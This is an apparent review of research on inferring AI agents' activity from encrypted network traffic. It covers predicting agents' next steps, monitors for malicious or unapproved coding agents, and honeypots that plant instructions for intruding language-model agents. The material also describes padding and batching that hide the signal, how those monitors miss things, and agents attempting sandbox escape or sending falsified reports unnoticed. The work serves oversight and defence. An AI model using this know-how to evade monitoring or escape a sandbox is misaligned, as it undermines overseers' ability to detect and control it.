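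Holding a particular operator responsible would be much harder. Thousands of customers may use the same product, and a fingerprint of the product doesn't distinguish between them. The site would need other evidence to identify the customer, such as an account or the vendor's records. Operators can also alter what their agents reveal. Skyvern, one of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study, already reported a false screen size and time zone. A fingerprint is therefore more useful for deciding how to treat a visit than for proving who sent the agent.

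## Predicting an agent's next step before it acts

To predict an agent's next step, an observer has to recognise the job from how it starts and know how such jobs usually continue. Dangol's study of traffic between agents that work together under open protocols is the most direct test of this so far.

### Two protocols and the record they leave

Agents can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to work with tools and a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), to hand work to other agents, which may belong to different companies. Google released A2A in April 2025. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations supported it a year later, and companies were using it in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT. The developers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count close to half a billion downloads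 of its main software kits a month.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how one agent delegates work to another. Each agent publishes a card, a file at a fixed address on its website that lists its skills and how to reach it. A client agent reads the card and sends a message, and the other agent usually opens a task. The client can then check for updates repeatedly, keep a connection open to receive them, or supply an address where the other agent can send them. The client never learns the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan.

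Dangol uses the term "communication graph" for the visible record of these contacts: which agent contacted which, when, how often and with how much data. The cards are public, so an address alone can reveal what kind of help an agent is looking for. If an agent looks up a sanctions-screening service and then contacts a payment service and a contract-review service, it is probably helping to arrange a cross-border deal.

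An eavesdropper can't see tool names or arguments because they travel inside the encrypted connection. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required clients to copy the tool's name into a header, a labelled line at the top of each request, so that gateways can route the request without reading the rest. A hosting company that decrypts the connection can read this header, but it could already read the whole request. Tool developers can have some arguments copied into headers too, though the MCP project tells them not to do this with passwords or personal data. The operator of an MCP server sees both names and arguments regardless of the headers. *IntentMiner* (2025) infers users' purposes from logs of both, whereas Dangol's observer has only the communication graph.

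### Who could follow a whole job

A few companies host most of the servers that agents contact. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google fronted 75% of the reachable MCP endpoints in Dangol's crawl, and Cloudflare alone fronted 42%.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found even greater concentration. Of 179 servers listed in two public directories in June 2025, 76 responded, and 65 of those (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. The figure is so high mainly because 56 of the 76 came from one directory, Smithery, and shared a single domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, so were 9 of the other 20 (45%), which is close to Dangol's 42%.

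Both studies counted servers, not traffic. A few popular servers may handle most requests, and more than half of the servers in Sohail's sample didn't respond.

A hosting company would rarely see a whole job, because it sees only the traffic to its own customers. Suppose a job contacts four servers, each with an independent 42% chance of being behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare would then see part of the job 89% of the time, but all four contacts only 3% of the time. Even if the three largest hosting companies pooled their records, they would see all four in just 32% of jobs. An internet provider close to the coordinating agent would see more, because all of that agent's contacts pass through its network. Dangol's main experiment gives the observer a similarly complete view.

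### What the opening of a job reveals

For this experiment, Dangol recorded 270 jobs carried out by the official A2A sample agents. Each agent ran unmodified on its own server and called real models from OpenAI and Google. A coordinating program combined the agents to perform nine classes of task, using three combinations for each class. The recordings contained only the endpoints, times, sizes and directions of messages.

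A classifier given a complete recording named the class of task correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With only the first three tenths of a job, it was right 37% of the time, and with the first four tenths it was as accurate as with the complete recording.

When Dangol merged each streamed reply into a single observation, the average number of observations per job fell from 376 to 11. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the classifier didn't need the fine detail of streamed replies. With so few observations, the jump from 37% to 67% may come from a single additional observation, perhaps the first sign of another agent joining the job.

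Addresses contributed little, because all the agents worked behind one coordinator. They could matter much more where agents contact each other directly. In a separate test with six simulated task classes, the addresses alone identified the class every time.

An observer watching a live job can't tell when it is 40% complete. Cutting a finished recording at a fixed fraction also leaks some information about the job's total length, because 30% of a long job contains more messages than 30% of a short one. This leak probably didn't matter much, since the classifier was right 37% of the time after 10% of the job in a comparison that left out measures of length.

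These scores measure how well the classifier named the class of task, not how well it predicted the next step, though the two are closely linked in this collection. The classifier also named the exact combination of agents (out of 27) 68% of the time. An observer who knows the combination knows which agents the coordinator has yet to contact, but not what it will ask them.

Dangol also tested the method on MCP, where the classifier picked the correct class out of five 99% of the time. Each class was a fixed sequence of calls to tools with distinctive responses, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method works on real agents. But all the calls went to the same server, which shows that an observer can recognise a sequence without relying on differences in address. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake, so current traffic will look somewhat different.

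### From naming a task to profiting from it

Someone who wants to profit from a prediction has to decide which jobs to act on before they finish, and can usually act on only a few. Dangol measures how well an observer makes this choice with the capture ratio:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observer's gain} - \text{gain from random choice}}{\text{gain from perfect choice} - \text{gain from random choice}}$$

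The ratio is 0 for an observer who does no better than chance and 1 for one who always picks the right jobs. In the main experiment, the observer wants one class of task, every job of that class is worth the same, and the observer can act on exactly as many jobs as there are in the class. Call that number $B$, the base rate of the class $p$, and the share of the observer's picks that are right $P$. The observer gains $BP$, random choice gains $Bp$ and perfect choice gains $B$, so

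$$\kappa = \frac{P - p}{1 - p}.$$

With nine equally common classes, $p$ is 1/9. Dangol measured a capture ratio of 0.63 for complete recordings, which means that

$$P = \frac{1}{9} + 0.63 \times \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.67.$$

After the opening fifth of each job, the ratio was 0.41, so about 48% of the picks were right. Each class contains 30 of the 270 jobs. An observer who picks 30 jobs for one class would therefore get about 20 right from complete recordings, 14 from the opening fifth, and 3 by picking at random.

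This 67% happens to match the classifier's overall accuracy but measures something different. Accuracy covers every job, while an observer who can act on only a few needs to be right about the ones that look most promising. In one simulation with defences in place, the classifier still identified the task correctly 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but the capture ratio was only 0.12.

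A low base rate would also reduce the share of this observer's picks that are right. When 20 of its 30 picks are right, it has wrongly picked 10 of the 240 other jobs. If only one job in a thousand were of the wanted kind, about 1.6% of its picks would be right at the same threshold.

A task's class may also be a poor guide to its value. A contract review could concern an office lease or the takeover of a company. In Dangol's simulations, the capture ratio fell from 0.86 when class fully determined a task's value to 0.01 when the two were unrelated. Competition reduces the gain further, because observers who pick the same task have to share its value.

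### Acting before the agent does

Dangol next tested whether a program could act on a prediction in time, using a closed system with agents and prizes created for the test. One agent repeatedly exchanged messages with a helper, then asked for a scarce prize that went to whoever asked first. A competing program watched the sizes and timing of those messages, predicted the agent's next step, and tried to ask first.

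There were three versions of the test, with 100 rounds under each condition. The table shows how often the competitor succeeded in the rounds that mattered:

| What the competitor had to predict | Guessing | Ordinary encrypted traffic | Padded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the job was valuable | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Which of four services the agent would use | 25% | 100% | 26% |
| Which of six items the agent would bid for | 17% | 100% | 18% |

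The padded traffic served as a control because padding hid the differences between openings but let the competitor race as before. The competitor's success rate fell to about chance, so its earlier wins had depended on predicting the agent's next step, not just on speed.

The perfect scores show that a program can read the traffic, make a prediction and act on it before an agent takes its next step, but not how often this would work outside the test, because Dangol made the traffic of the first exchange depend on the type of job. With the sample agents, whose traffic nobody had designed to be distinctive, the classifier was right only 37% of the time when it was 30% of the way through a job. No one has yet demonstrated the whole sequence against agents in commercial use.

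Dangol compares the threat to front-running on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders see other people's pending transactions and trade ahead of them. Those traders can read the transactions, while someone observing an agent has to infer its next step from encrypted traffic. Opportunities to profit this way may grow as agents handle more money. More than 60 organisations already support a payment standard that extends A2A, according to the Linux Foundation.

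### Where the prediction fails

The classifier in the main experiment had trained on examples of all 27 combinations of agents. To test whether it could generalize, Dangol left each combination out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy fell from 67% to 18%, not far above the 11% expected from guessing. In seven of the nine classes, the classifier got no examples right, although it had trained on the other two combinations for the same task.

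All of the classifier's correct answers therefore came from the other two classes, where it must have been right about 80% of the time, perhaps because the combinations of agents in those classes resemble one another. In general, it recognised particular combinations rather than the task they shared. So Dangol claims only that an observer can recognise recurring jobs, and concludes that the communication graph alone does not reveal the task behind a new, one-off job.

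Ordinary software is at least as easy to recognise. Dangol ran the same kind of classifier on traffic between microservices, small programs that call one another inside a company's data centre. With nine classes and the same number of recordings, it was right 92% of the time for microservices and 66% for agents. From the first tenth of each recording, it was right 87% and 37% of the time. The comparison doesn't suggest that agents are unusually easy to recognise, though it may favour microservices, because each class consisted of all the recordings that began with the same program, and that program largely determines which others run.

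Dangol argues that outsiders may be able to observe and interfere with agents from different companies, because these agents contact each other over public networks. Traffic between microservices, by contrast, stays inside a data centre whose owner already knows what they are doing.

Even when the job is familiar, the communication graph shows coordination but not the agent's internal planning. If an agent considers three suppliers and contacts one, the graph doesn't show the other two or the reason for the choice.

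### A plan or a routine?

The classifier very likely recognises routines. It fails on most unfamiliar combinations of agents and does better on microservices, which follow fixed code and have no plans to discover. Many commercial agents also follow a sequence that a developer chose in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies. One insurance agent always looked up a patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. An observer could predict the second step from the first by recognising the company's procedure, without learning anything about the agent's reasoning.

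An agent's routines make its next step easier to predict, even for predictors that can read everything it does. Some systems save time by having a small model guess the agent's next action and starting on it early. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), the share of correct guesses rose from about 28% to over 50% as the small model built up a memory of past runs, but didn't improve without that memory.

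In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026) collected sequences of actions that recur across an agent's runs. Their system used these sequences to skip steps in 62% of tasks on one benchmark and 86% on another. But they found that a match with a known sequence is, by itself, only weak evidence that the agent will follow the rest of it, so their system also waits for the main model to choose the first predicted action before skipping ahead. An eavesdropper has weaker evidence, because it has to guess even the match from encrypted traffic.

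The best argument that the classifier predicts plans is that agents also develop routines that nobody wrote for them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. The sequences of tools scored 0.87 for similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. No developer had fixed the order of the tools, so the models were choosing much the same approach each time. An observer who recognises that approach is predicting what the model itself will decide to do. If the observer only wants to know whether a payment comes next, it may not matter whether the model makes it through reasoning or habit.

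Such predictions could also often be useful, because much of what agents do is repetitive. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three commercial applications, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions, and found that agents repeated tool requests across sessions.

However, models don't always approach a task in the same way. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), identical inputs led to an average of 2.3 different action sequences per task for the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.2 for the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B. In Yagubyan's tests, vague requests lowered the similarity of tool sequences to 0.79. When two runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60% of the time. An observer who waits for those steps may therefore predict the rest more reliably, but most of the tasks took only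 a few steps, so there may be little left to predict.

There is stronger evidence that Dangol's classifier recognises routines than that it infers goals. It usually can't recognise a task when a group of agents goes about it in a new way, as it should if it had worked out what they were trying to do. Recognising routines may be enough to outbid a purchasing agent that makes the same kind of purchase every day. It wouldn't help with an agent that starts a familiar job in the usual way and then does something else, because the classifier would predict the usual next step.

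## Using network traffic to oversee agents

An employer can find out what an agent did by reading its log, if one is available. But the log also contains whatever the employee typed and whatever files the agent opened, and an employee who installed an agent without permission is unlikely to hand the log over. Metadata (the time, size, direction and endpoints of messages) could avoid both problems, because a company's network carries traffic from both approved and unapproved agents, and software can analyse that traffic without decrypting it.

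Many employers have unauthorized AI use to detect. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. It is much harder to tell from network traffic what an agent is doing, and whether the work is harmful, than to notice that an agent is present. *ANT*, published in October 2026, set out to test whether traffic can reveal an agent's activity and whether it is harmful.

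### What ANT recorded

The researchers ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in five combinations of software and model. They recorded every packet in and out of two cloud servers, along with the agents' own logs. The whole collection cost $2,176.50, which is little for an employer or an eavesdropper. It contains 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, grouped into five scenarios, or task classes:

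| Scenario | Example | Runs | Runs in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | Fixing a bug in a real program | 516 | 35 |
| General questions | Combining facts from several web pages | 1,014 | 72 |
| Scientific evidence | Checking a claim against published papers | 853 | 60 |
| Operating applications | Posting in a forum through a browser | 315 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Breaking into a practice web shop | 416 | 20 |

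The three tasks in the misuse scenario are writing code for known attack techniques, trying to escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), and attacking the web shop. The researchers left out runs in which the model simply refused, so the results apply only to agents that comply.

They then tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. Five of these classify each network connection separately and combine the results. The other eight come from website fingerprinting and analyze the traffic of the whole run. All 13 were built for purposes other than monitoring agents, and the tests did not include AgentPrint, which was built for agents.

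The test was easier than real oversight in one respect, because each run had its own isolated network and no other program's traffic was mixed in. But the researchers also hid the network addresses so that a classifier could not memorise them, which made the test harder, since a real employer would have those addresses.

The addresses matter because similar steps can take different routes. When Claude Code searches the web, it sends the request to the model provider, whose servers run the search. An employer watching the company's gateway sees little except more traffic between the laptop and the provider. When Claude Code fetches a page, the laptop looks up the site's name, connects to the site and downloads the content. The employer would therefore learn which sites the agent visited but not which sites its search returned.

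### Malicious runs

All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly as malicious or harmless. But 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 90.4%. The table compares it with seven of the methods, with the published rates converted into numbers of runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, of 189 | Balanced accuracy |
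|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 90.4% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| YaTC | 92.8% | 5 | 0 | 63% |
| NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 | 63% |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 | 92% |

AWF caught three malicious runs and raised three false alarms, so it classified as many runs correctly as a detector that never raises an alarm. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. These were the first six in the table and Var-CNN, whose accuracy was 94.3%. Tik-Tok had the highest accuracy, 98.1%, and made four mistakes.

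The methods differed most in which kinds of misuse they caught. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote attack code or tried to escape the sandbox. Probing a website produces unusual traffic, while the traffic from writing malware looks much like that from ordinary coding.

Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse. This may be partly because they analyze the whole run and can detect patterns across it, such as repeated attempts after a failure. Four of the methods that failed classify each connection separately, and three of those then take a majority vote. If most connections in a malware-writing run are ordinary calls to the model, they will outvote any unusual ones. But AWF and Var-CNN did badly even though they also analyze the whole run, so this can't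 be the full explanation.

*ANT* takes these successes as evidence that abusive behaviour leaves identifiable signatures in traffic. The first of two reasons for caution is the small number of runs. TFusion and TrafficFormer each caught six malicious runs, all of them web attacks, and missed almost no web attacks. The test set therefore seems to have contained only six or seven web attacks, and about 14 runs of the other two kinds combined.

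The second is that the classifiers had already trained on all three malicious tasks. The researchers split the runs at random within each task, and the 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct assignments, so the same assignment could appear in both the training and test data. The classifiers may have learned to recognise traffic from these particular sets of prompts without learning any features common to misuse. *ANT* doesn't include a better test, which would train a classifier on two of the malicious tasks and check whether it recognised the third.

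### Kinds of work

Accuracy in identifying the five scenarios ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, with NetMamba the best. Always answering "general questions" would score 34%, so the weakest method learned little, and the best was right about twice as often as that. No method was best at recognising every scenario. NetMamba had also missed 15 of the 20 malicious runs in the other test, so an employer could not use one method for everything.

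The methods most often confused general questions with scientific evidence. Overall, they misclassified 35% of the evidence runs as general questions and 23% of the general questions as evidence runs. The two tasks involve similar steps, and model traffic makes up a little under 60% of the total in both. But they also differ in ways that a better method might use. For example, connections in the evidence runs lasted 60% longer on average and carried 37% more packets.

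The researchers also retrained the eight fingerprinting methods on only part of the traffic. When they kept just the calls to the model, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. When they removed only those calls, it fell by 4.3 points. So an employer that only wants to know what kind of work its agents do might get a better answer by ignoring the websites they visit, and it would learn much less about its staff.

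### Single steps

Eight of the methods also classified single steps, such as searching, reading a file or installing a program, into 47 groups. Their accuracy was between 35.5% and 46.2%. Random guessing would score about 2%, but always answering "search" would score 25%, because a quarter of the steps in the test were searches.

The ten most common groups of steps made up 72% of the test set but supplied 91% to 96% of each method's correct answers. The same method could have 90% recall in one group and zero in another. An overseer is usually more interested in rare steps, which may include attempts to get around a restriction, than in routine ones like reading a file. The test set contained only two steps in the group for such attempts.

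Some of the errors may come from the labels. The 47 groups were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of only about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers repeated the grouping from different starting points, the results agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. If a classifier confuses "search" with "API query", the reason may be that the labels don't clearly separate the two. The hidden addresses probably caused errors too. In one analysis, the classifier labeled 37 of 204 page fetches as searches, and seeing a connection to a new website would help to tell the two apart.

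However, the researchers used the agents' logs to split the traffic for the classifiers at the start of each step. An observer with only the traffic would first have to work out where each step began.

Even a correctly identified step gives only limited information about the scenario. From the logs, the researchers estimated that knowing which group a randomly chosen step belongs to gives 0.77 bits of information about the scenario. Choosing among five equally likely scenarios takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, so one correctly identified step would resolve about a third of the uncertainty. A sequence of steps is more informative. In one run against the web shop, the agent surveyed the site, listed its entry points and then attacked its database, and that order is more suspicious than any one of the steps.

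### Finding agents that nobody approved

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis took up a simpler question than *ANT* does, which is whether there is an unapproved agent on a laptop at all. They doubt that behaviour alone is enough to tell. They argue that any agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program connecting to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose one script contacts a language model every five seconds and runs a command after each reply, and another does the same with a website that lists software packages. A detector that uses only the kinds of program running and whether they have connections must flag both or neither.

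To test this, they built 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of them exact twins of agents. The artificial agents contacted real AI services but used invalid keys, so no model ever replied. Canale and Soulis compared their own program, Agent Detector, with three simpler rules. Agent Detector runs on the laptop and combines two kinds of evidence: whether a program is connected to a known AI service, and whether it also runs commands. These are the majority results over five repetitions:

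| What the detector looks for | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a known AI program | 0 | 0 |
| A script with an encrypted connection that also runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection that also runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| The identity of the service, combined with behaviour (Agent Detector) | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour-based rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector's perfect score is less reliable than it looks, because Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on this same test, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, on a single computer. They say the test is too small to rank the detectors. With 12 agents, even a perfect result is compatible with a true recall of 74%.

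Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. It runs once an hour, and for many services it identifies a connection by checking which domain names the laptop has recently looked up. Windows keeps those names for only a few minutes. In one experiment, 12 agents each held a connection open for six minutes, and Agent Detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. This problem doesn't affect connections to Anthropic, which publishes a range of addresses used only for its own service. But in 40 scans, Agent Detector found an intermittently connected agent only 15 times. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

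A network gateway runs continuously, so it could record the five-second agent's connection. It could also record traffic leaving the virtual machine. But it can't identify which program opened a connection, and the relay would probably evade it too. Evidence from the laptop is more useful to an employer that wants to talk to the right person about the right program. The gateway is better for detecting that something on the network has been overlooked.

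Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument from twins is also limited because their rules ignored the fine timing of the traffic. A model's streamed reply has a recognisable rhythm, and an agent tends to run a command just after a reply ends. A detector that used these patterns might tell an agent from an ordinary script without knowing the service's address. Canale and Soulis leave that test to future work.

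### Watching who contacts whom

Agents that work in teams leave another kind of record. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, a September paper from MIT and the US Air Force, propose to summarise it in a traffic matrix, a table with a row for every sender and a column for every recipient. Each entry is a complex number,

$$A(i,j) = v + u\sqrt{-1},$$

where $v$ is the number of messages from agent $i$ to agent $j$ that arrived and $u$ is the number that failed. An entry of $12 + 3\sqrt{-1}$ means that 12 messages arrived and three did not. The imaginary part is just a convenient way to store two counts in one cell. A second matrix records every hop along the way, in case agents pass messages on for one another.

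The researchers tried this in a simulation in which a coordinator sends agents to map a grid. In the basic version, the agents follow a simple rule rather than use a language model. If all orders and reports go through the coordinator, only the first row and first column of the matrix should have entries, so a message between two other agents stands out. In another version, the coordinator gives orders to two lieutenants, who direct the other three agents. The matrix then shows the chain of command, and a junior agent that contacted the coordinator directly would fill a cell that should be empty.

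The idea is attractive because an overseer needs only a statement of who should be talking to whom, not the content of the messages or labelled examples of misconduct. But Tsoukatos and colleagues did not plant any misbehaving agents, so they have no detection rate to report. The method would also work much less well in a team whose members may all talk to one another, because no pair of agents would be expected to have zero traffic.

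Failed messages are ambiguous too. In the version with the shortest radio range, many messages failed because the agents had moved too far apart. An agent that plans to falsify its report can still send it to the right recipient at the usual time, which leaves the matrix unchanged.

### Speed as a sign of an AI intruder

Organisations also have to watch for agents that belong to someone else. Speed is one possible clue, since a language model can read and answer a screen of text faster than a person can. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to use this to find AI agents among the attackers who constantly probe computers on the internet. They set up honeypots (decoy machines made to look vulnerable) and hid instructions to language models in the text an intruder would see after logging in.

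An ordinary attack script ignores such instructions, while a language model may follow them. A person could follow them too, so the researchers also measured response time. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

In about three months the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which looked like possible AI agents. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project based on a slightly earlier count, only one candidate had passed both tests, and seven had passed only the first. One of the slow candidates often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who had followed the instructions in the text. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 14 possible and three confirmed agents among 16.6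 million attempts.

A fast response could rule out a person but could not distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary attack script, because most scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds. With about one candidate AI agent per million attempts, an alarm based on speed alone would have been almost useless.

Agents can also be slower than people by some measures. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared 12 people with three agent set-ups and six kinds of script on shopping tasks. The median gap between requests to the website was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripts. People probably look fast here because a single click can make a browser send many requests, while an agent has to wait for its model between steps. A threshold that worked for GPT-4o at a command line in 2024 would misclassify these agents as people. Speed may still help when combined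 with other signs. Four classifiers using 40 features of each visit told the three groups apart with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they had not trained on.

The best-known case of speed as evidence comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates from the operation's tempo, volume of requests and pattern of activity that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Activity peaked at several operations per second. Anthropic's summary first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

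The company also saw that far more data went into the model than came out, which it took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

This is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. But Anthropic, as the model's provider, already knew that the requests came to Claude, and it could read them. A victim watching its own network would have had more trouble telling that an AI agent was involved, because the attackers mostly used standard scanning and password-cracking tools, which are fast no matter who starts them. Speed also depends on how someone deploys an agent. The attackers ran several copies of Claude in parallel, which may account for much of the difference from the slow shoppers in Xu and Li's study.

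The attack's speed didn't reveal its purpose either. The attackers had told Claude they were testing defences for a security company, and a genuine test could be just as fast. They had also split the work into pieces that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This supports watching patterns over time as well as single messages, though Anthropic doesn't explain which pattern led to the detection.

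A defender who controls the target can learn more about an intruder by making it do something revealing. Developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, so Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) built decoy services that release a password only after a written request. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time from what the agents declared and how they wrote. They left the analysis of raw network traffic for later.

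### The privacy cost

Limiting oversight to metadata protects employees' privacy only if the employer doesn't infer too much from it. Canale and Soulis object to traffic analysis because a monitor that infers topics comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that an oversight tool should leave alone. An employer could use the same methods that let an eavesdropper recover much of a chatbot's legal advice, or work out from a list of websites that someone is thinking of moving abroad. *ANT* acknowledges that attackers could use its methods to infer private activities. One of its 20 tasks is answering biomedical questions, and a monitor trained to recognise that kind of work might also recognise an employee asking about an illness.

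An employer also has an advantage over most eavesdroppers because it knows who uses each laptop and can collect traffic for years. Even Agent Detector, which never reads prompts or files, produces an hourly record of which tools are active. Canale and Soulis point out that over time these records form a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

They say the EU's data protection regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis for such monitoring, tell staff what it collects and collect only what the purpose requires. In France, an employer must also check that no less intrusive method would work and, if it has at least 50 employees, consult the works council first. Their own program shows users a notice whenever it finds an unapproved agent, while Microsoft's comparable tool runs silently.

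Topic inference is hard to justify under a test that asks whether a less intrusive method would work. To find unapproved agents, an employer usually needs only the name of the program and the service it contacts. To check an approved agent's work, the employer can keep the agent's logs, tell staff that it does so and restrict who may open them. Reading logs is more intrusive for the people whose logs are read, but it is far more reliable than a classifier that names fewer than half of the steps correctly.

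The strongest case for metadata is using it to choose which logs a person reads. In *ANT*'s test, Deep Fingerprinting flagged 19 of the 209 runs, 17 of them malicious. A reviewer who opened only those logs would have left 91% of the runs unread and missed three malicious ones. In a real company, where malicious runs are much rarer, most of the flagged logs would be harmless. This filter would also flag employees whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security testers, so the reviewer would read their messages far more often than anyone else's.

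## Hiding the traffic signal, and what that does to oversight

A service can make its traffic less revealing by changing the size, timing, number or apparent source of its messages. Researchers have tested five main ways to do this.

| Measure | What it hides | What it leaves visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: adding meaningless bytes | Exact message sizes | Timing, number of messages, addresses | Bandwidth |
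| Batching: sending several tokens or messages together | Sizes of single tokens and the gaps between them | Total size, pace of the batches, addresses | Delay |
| Dummy packets: mixing fake messages with real ones | Which messages are real | Addresses and often the overall shape | Bandwidth |
| Changing identifiers: using a new name or address for each interaction | Which interactions involve the same agent | Size, timing and number of messages | Harder login and delivery |
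| Constant-rate cover traffic: sending equal-sized messages at a fixed pace, with dummies in the gaps | Size, timing and number of real messages | Addresses, and when the stream starts and stops | A lot of bandwidth, and some delay |

Fixed padding brings every message up to the same size, so an observer learns nothing from the sizes. Random padding adds less data but hides less. Suppose a service sends each token as its own message, adds between 0 and 48 bytes to it, and uses tokens that are one letter longer on average for one subject than for another. In a single message, the padding typically differs from its average by about 14 bytes, which hides the extra letter. Over 400 messages, the extra letters add up to 400 bytes, but the total padding typically differs from its average by only about 280 bytes, because high and low values partly cancel out.

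Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of padding on their medical chatbots. A classifier had to identify which of 50 questions a patient had asked. Padding every packet's text to 1,024 bytes reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, no better than guessing. Random padding of up to 48 bytes reduced accuracy to close to 2% on two of the three systems, but on the third it fell only from 100% to 27%.

The fixed padding made the text in each packet 230 times as large, and the random padding made it five to eight times as large. The 230-fold figure overstates how much larger whole packets become, because it leaves out the fixed data sent with each message. DeepSeek's API, for example, sends about 264 bytes of such data with every token. If Wei and colleagues' packets had carried the same amount, fixed padding would have made them only about five times as large.

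Sending tokens in batches delays the text. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, a service that sends five at a time updates the screen every 100 milliseconds, which few readers would notice. With batches of 20, it updates every 400 milliseconds. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 rounds of drafting and checking, the classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 9% on one system and from 100% to 52% on another. At the extreme, a service can send the whole reply at once, but the reply's length and the wait for it can still reveal something.

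### Tests on commercial chatbots

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, batching and dummy packets against their detector, which identifies questions about money laundering. The model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI and Microsoft both serve. The scores are area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where a perfect detector gets 100%.

| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it | How they tested it |
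|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recorded OpenAI traffic |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recorded OpenAI traffic |
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | New recordings from Microsoft's Azure, with and without padding |

These reductions are small partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose a model on which the countermeasures worked poorly. For most of the other models they tested, simulated batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But batching did not always protect the real services that already used it. The best detector still scored 99.1% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. A provider therefore can't assume that a batch size will protect its own service because it worked in a simulation or for another company.

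The effect of dummy packets varied just as much. When a detector used only message sizes, they lowered its score from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no useful difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash (81.0% before and 81.7% after). Dummy packets don't delay the real tokens, but they double or triple the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or think the padding on Azure probably makes the attack impractical, although 92.9% is still a high score. They may be right for rare topics, since Microsoft's unpadded GPT-4o had a similar score and a projected precision of only about 1%. But Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, which scored 93.4% in the main experiment, had a projected precision of 100% when the detector had to catch only 5% of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or don't report a projection for the padded traffic. These projections also assume that one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic,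 and the proportion would be much higher for an observer who already suspects a particular person.

### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare was the first to respond after Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that token lengths could reveal a reply. It announced a fix for all customers of its two AI services, Workers AI and AI Gateway, that adds a string of random length to each streamed token.

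Most of the other known fixes followed after McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. They report that OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" that holds random text of varying length, Azure copied it, and Mistral added a similar field called "p".

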